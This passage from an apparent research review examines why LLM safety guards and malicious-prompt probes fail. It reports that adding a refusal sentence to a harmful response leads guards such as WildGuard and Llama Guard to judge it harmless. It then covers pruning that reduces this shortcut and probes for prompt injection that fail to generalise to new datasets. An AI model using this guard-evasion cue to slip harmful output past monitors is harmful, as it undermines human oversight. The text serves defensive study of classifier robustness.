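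The share of flags that were wrong fell from 31% to 25%, but the share of harmful prompts that got through more than doubled, from 6.4% to 13.7%. Raising the guard's threshold would also normally trade recall for precision, so these averages don't show that its judgement improved. The lost recall is what one would expect if keywords had helped the guard find real harm, since discounting them gives it no new information about intent. Kennedy and colleagues saw the same thing in hate speech classifiers when they deleted identity terms.

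Feng and colleagues looked for the parts of a guard that produce the refusal shortcut. They froze the guard's weights and trained an on/off switch for each attention head and neuron. They trained the switches so that the parts left on would reproduce the guard's original outputs on ordinary examples, while the parts switched off would, when used alone, reproduce its mistakes on 300 harmful responses with an added refusal sentence. A penalty kept the switched-off group small, and the researchers then permanently disabled that group. They used a slightly different procedure for GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning.

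The table shows results on WildGuardTest with refusal sentences at the start of the response. The precision figures are calculated from the recall and F1 scores that the team reports.

| Guard | Parts disabled | Harmful verdicts flipped | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 8.6% | 37.7% → 2.9% | 67% → 72% | 87% → 81% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 2.7% | 21.7% → 11.7% | 74% → 77% | 83% → 76% |
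| GuardReasoner-8B | 4.3% | 16.0% → 8.5% | 76% → 78% | 84% → 83% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1.6% | 18.1% → 0.4% | 64% → 77% | 70% → 56% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.9% | 6.4% → 0.4% | 62% → 77% | 83% → 71% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 0.9% | 8.9% → 0.4% | 77% → 73% | 76% → 73% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.7% | 6.0% → 0.0% | 81% → 82% | 77% → 76% |

The average flip rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The team trained the switches only on sentences at the start of a response, but flips also fell on average for sentences in the middle and at the end, and on two other datasets. The guards could still recognise real refusals, and their average recall dropped only from 98.9% to 96.9%. This suggests that recognising a refusal and treating it as proof of harmlessness depend partly on different components.

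Feng and colleagues conclude that ordinary performance did not suffer, because the average F1 score hardly changed. But some guards became more likely to call responses harmful, which the average doesn't show. Judging by the reported figures, the smaller Llama Guard's false positives roughly doubled, from about 6% to 12% of harmless responses. A guard more inclined to answer "harmful" is also harder to flip, so part of its improvement may not come from relying less on the shortcut. This objection is much weaker for Qwen3Guard-8B and GuardReasoner-8B, whose precision barely changed.

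Unlike the keyword correction, masking raised recall on harmful responses in six of the seven guards. WildGuard could judge most responses without the refusal cue, using the remaining 91% of its parts. It already had access to a better signal than the refusal cue, but its training data had never made using that signal necessary. The tests after masking varied only refusal wording, so it is unknown what WildGuard now relies on.

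### Why the standard methods failed on new datasets

Machine-learning researchers have general methods for making classifiers work better on new sources of data. Fomin tested seven interventions on his probes for malicious prompts and measured the change in accuracy when he left whole datasets out of training. All but the last used Llama 3.1 8B.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
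|---|---|
| Training against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, but more mildly | −0.5 |
| Balancing the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Removing 22 shortcut features (Gemma 3 27B) | +0.7 |

Fomin compares these changes with the 8.4-point AUC gap between ordinary cross-validation and left-out datasets. The comparison is loose because accuracy and AUC are different measures, but none of the changes comes close to solving the problem. He did not search the settings exhaustively, and he doesn't claim that these methods can never work.

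The reweighting methods had little chance of success. If every Mosscap prompt is an attack and every Enron email is harmless, the source predicts the label no matter how much weight each dataset gets. The matched examples in the refusal experiment provided exceptions to that pattern, which may be why 248 of them worked better than any reweighting of the existing data.

Removing the information about the source failed for another reason. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the directions that identify the dataset clearly affect the probe. But when a dataset contains only one kind of attack, that attack is part of what identifies it. Removing the information that identifies InjecAgent prompts can therefore also remove the evidence that a tool's output contains a hidden instruction.

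Removing individual shortcut features had only a small effect, and this is the closest the safety literature comes to testing whether one cue replaces another. Fomin suggests that other features compensated for the missing ones, as the small-network results would predict. The removed features may instead have contributed little to the errors on new datasets. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking which features gained weight after the removal and whether they too depended on a single dataset.

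Collecting harmful and harmless prompts from the same source should help more than any of these corrections, but it isn't a complete solution either. Accuracy also fell on left-out datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, by 25 points for Jayavibhav, so some of what a probe learns from a balanced dataset is evidently still specific to that dataset.
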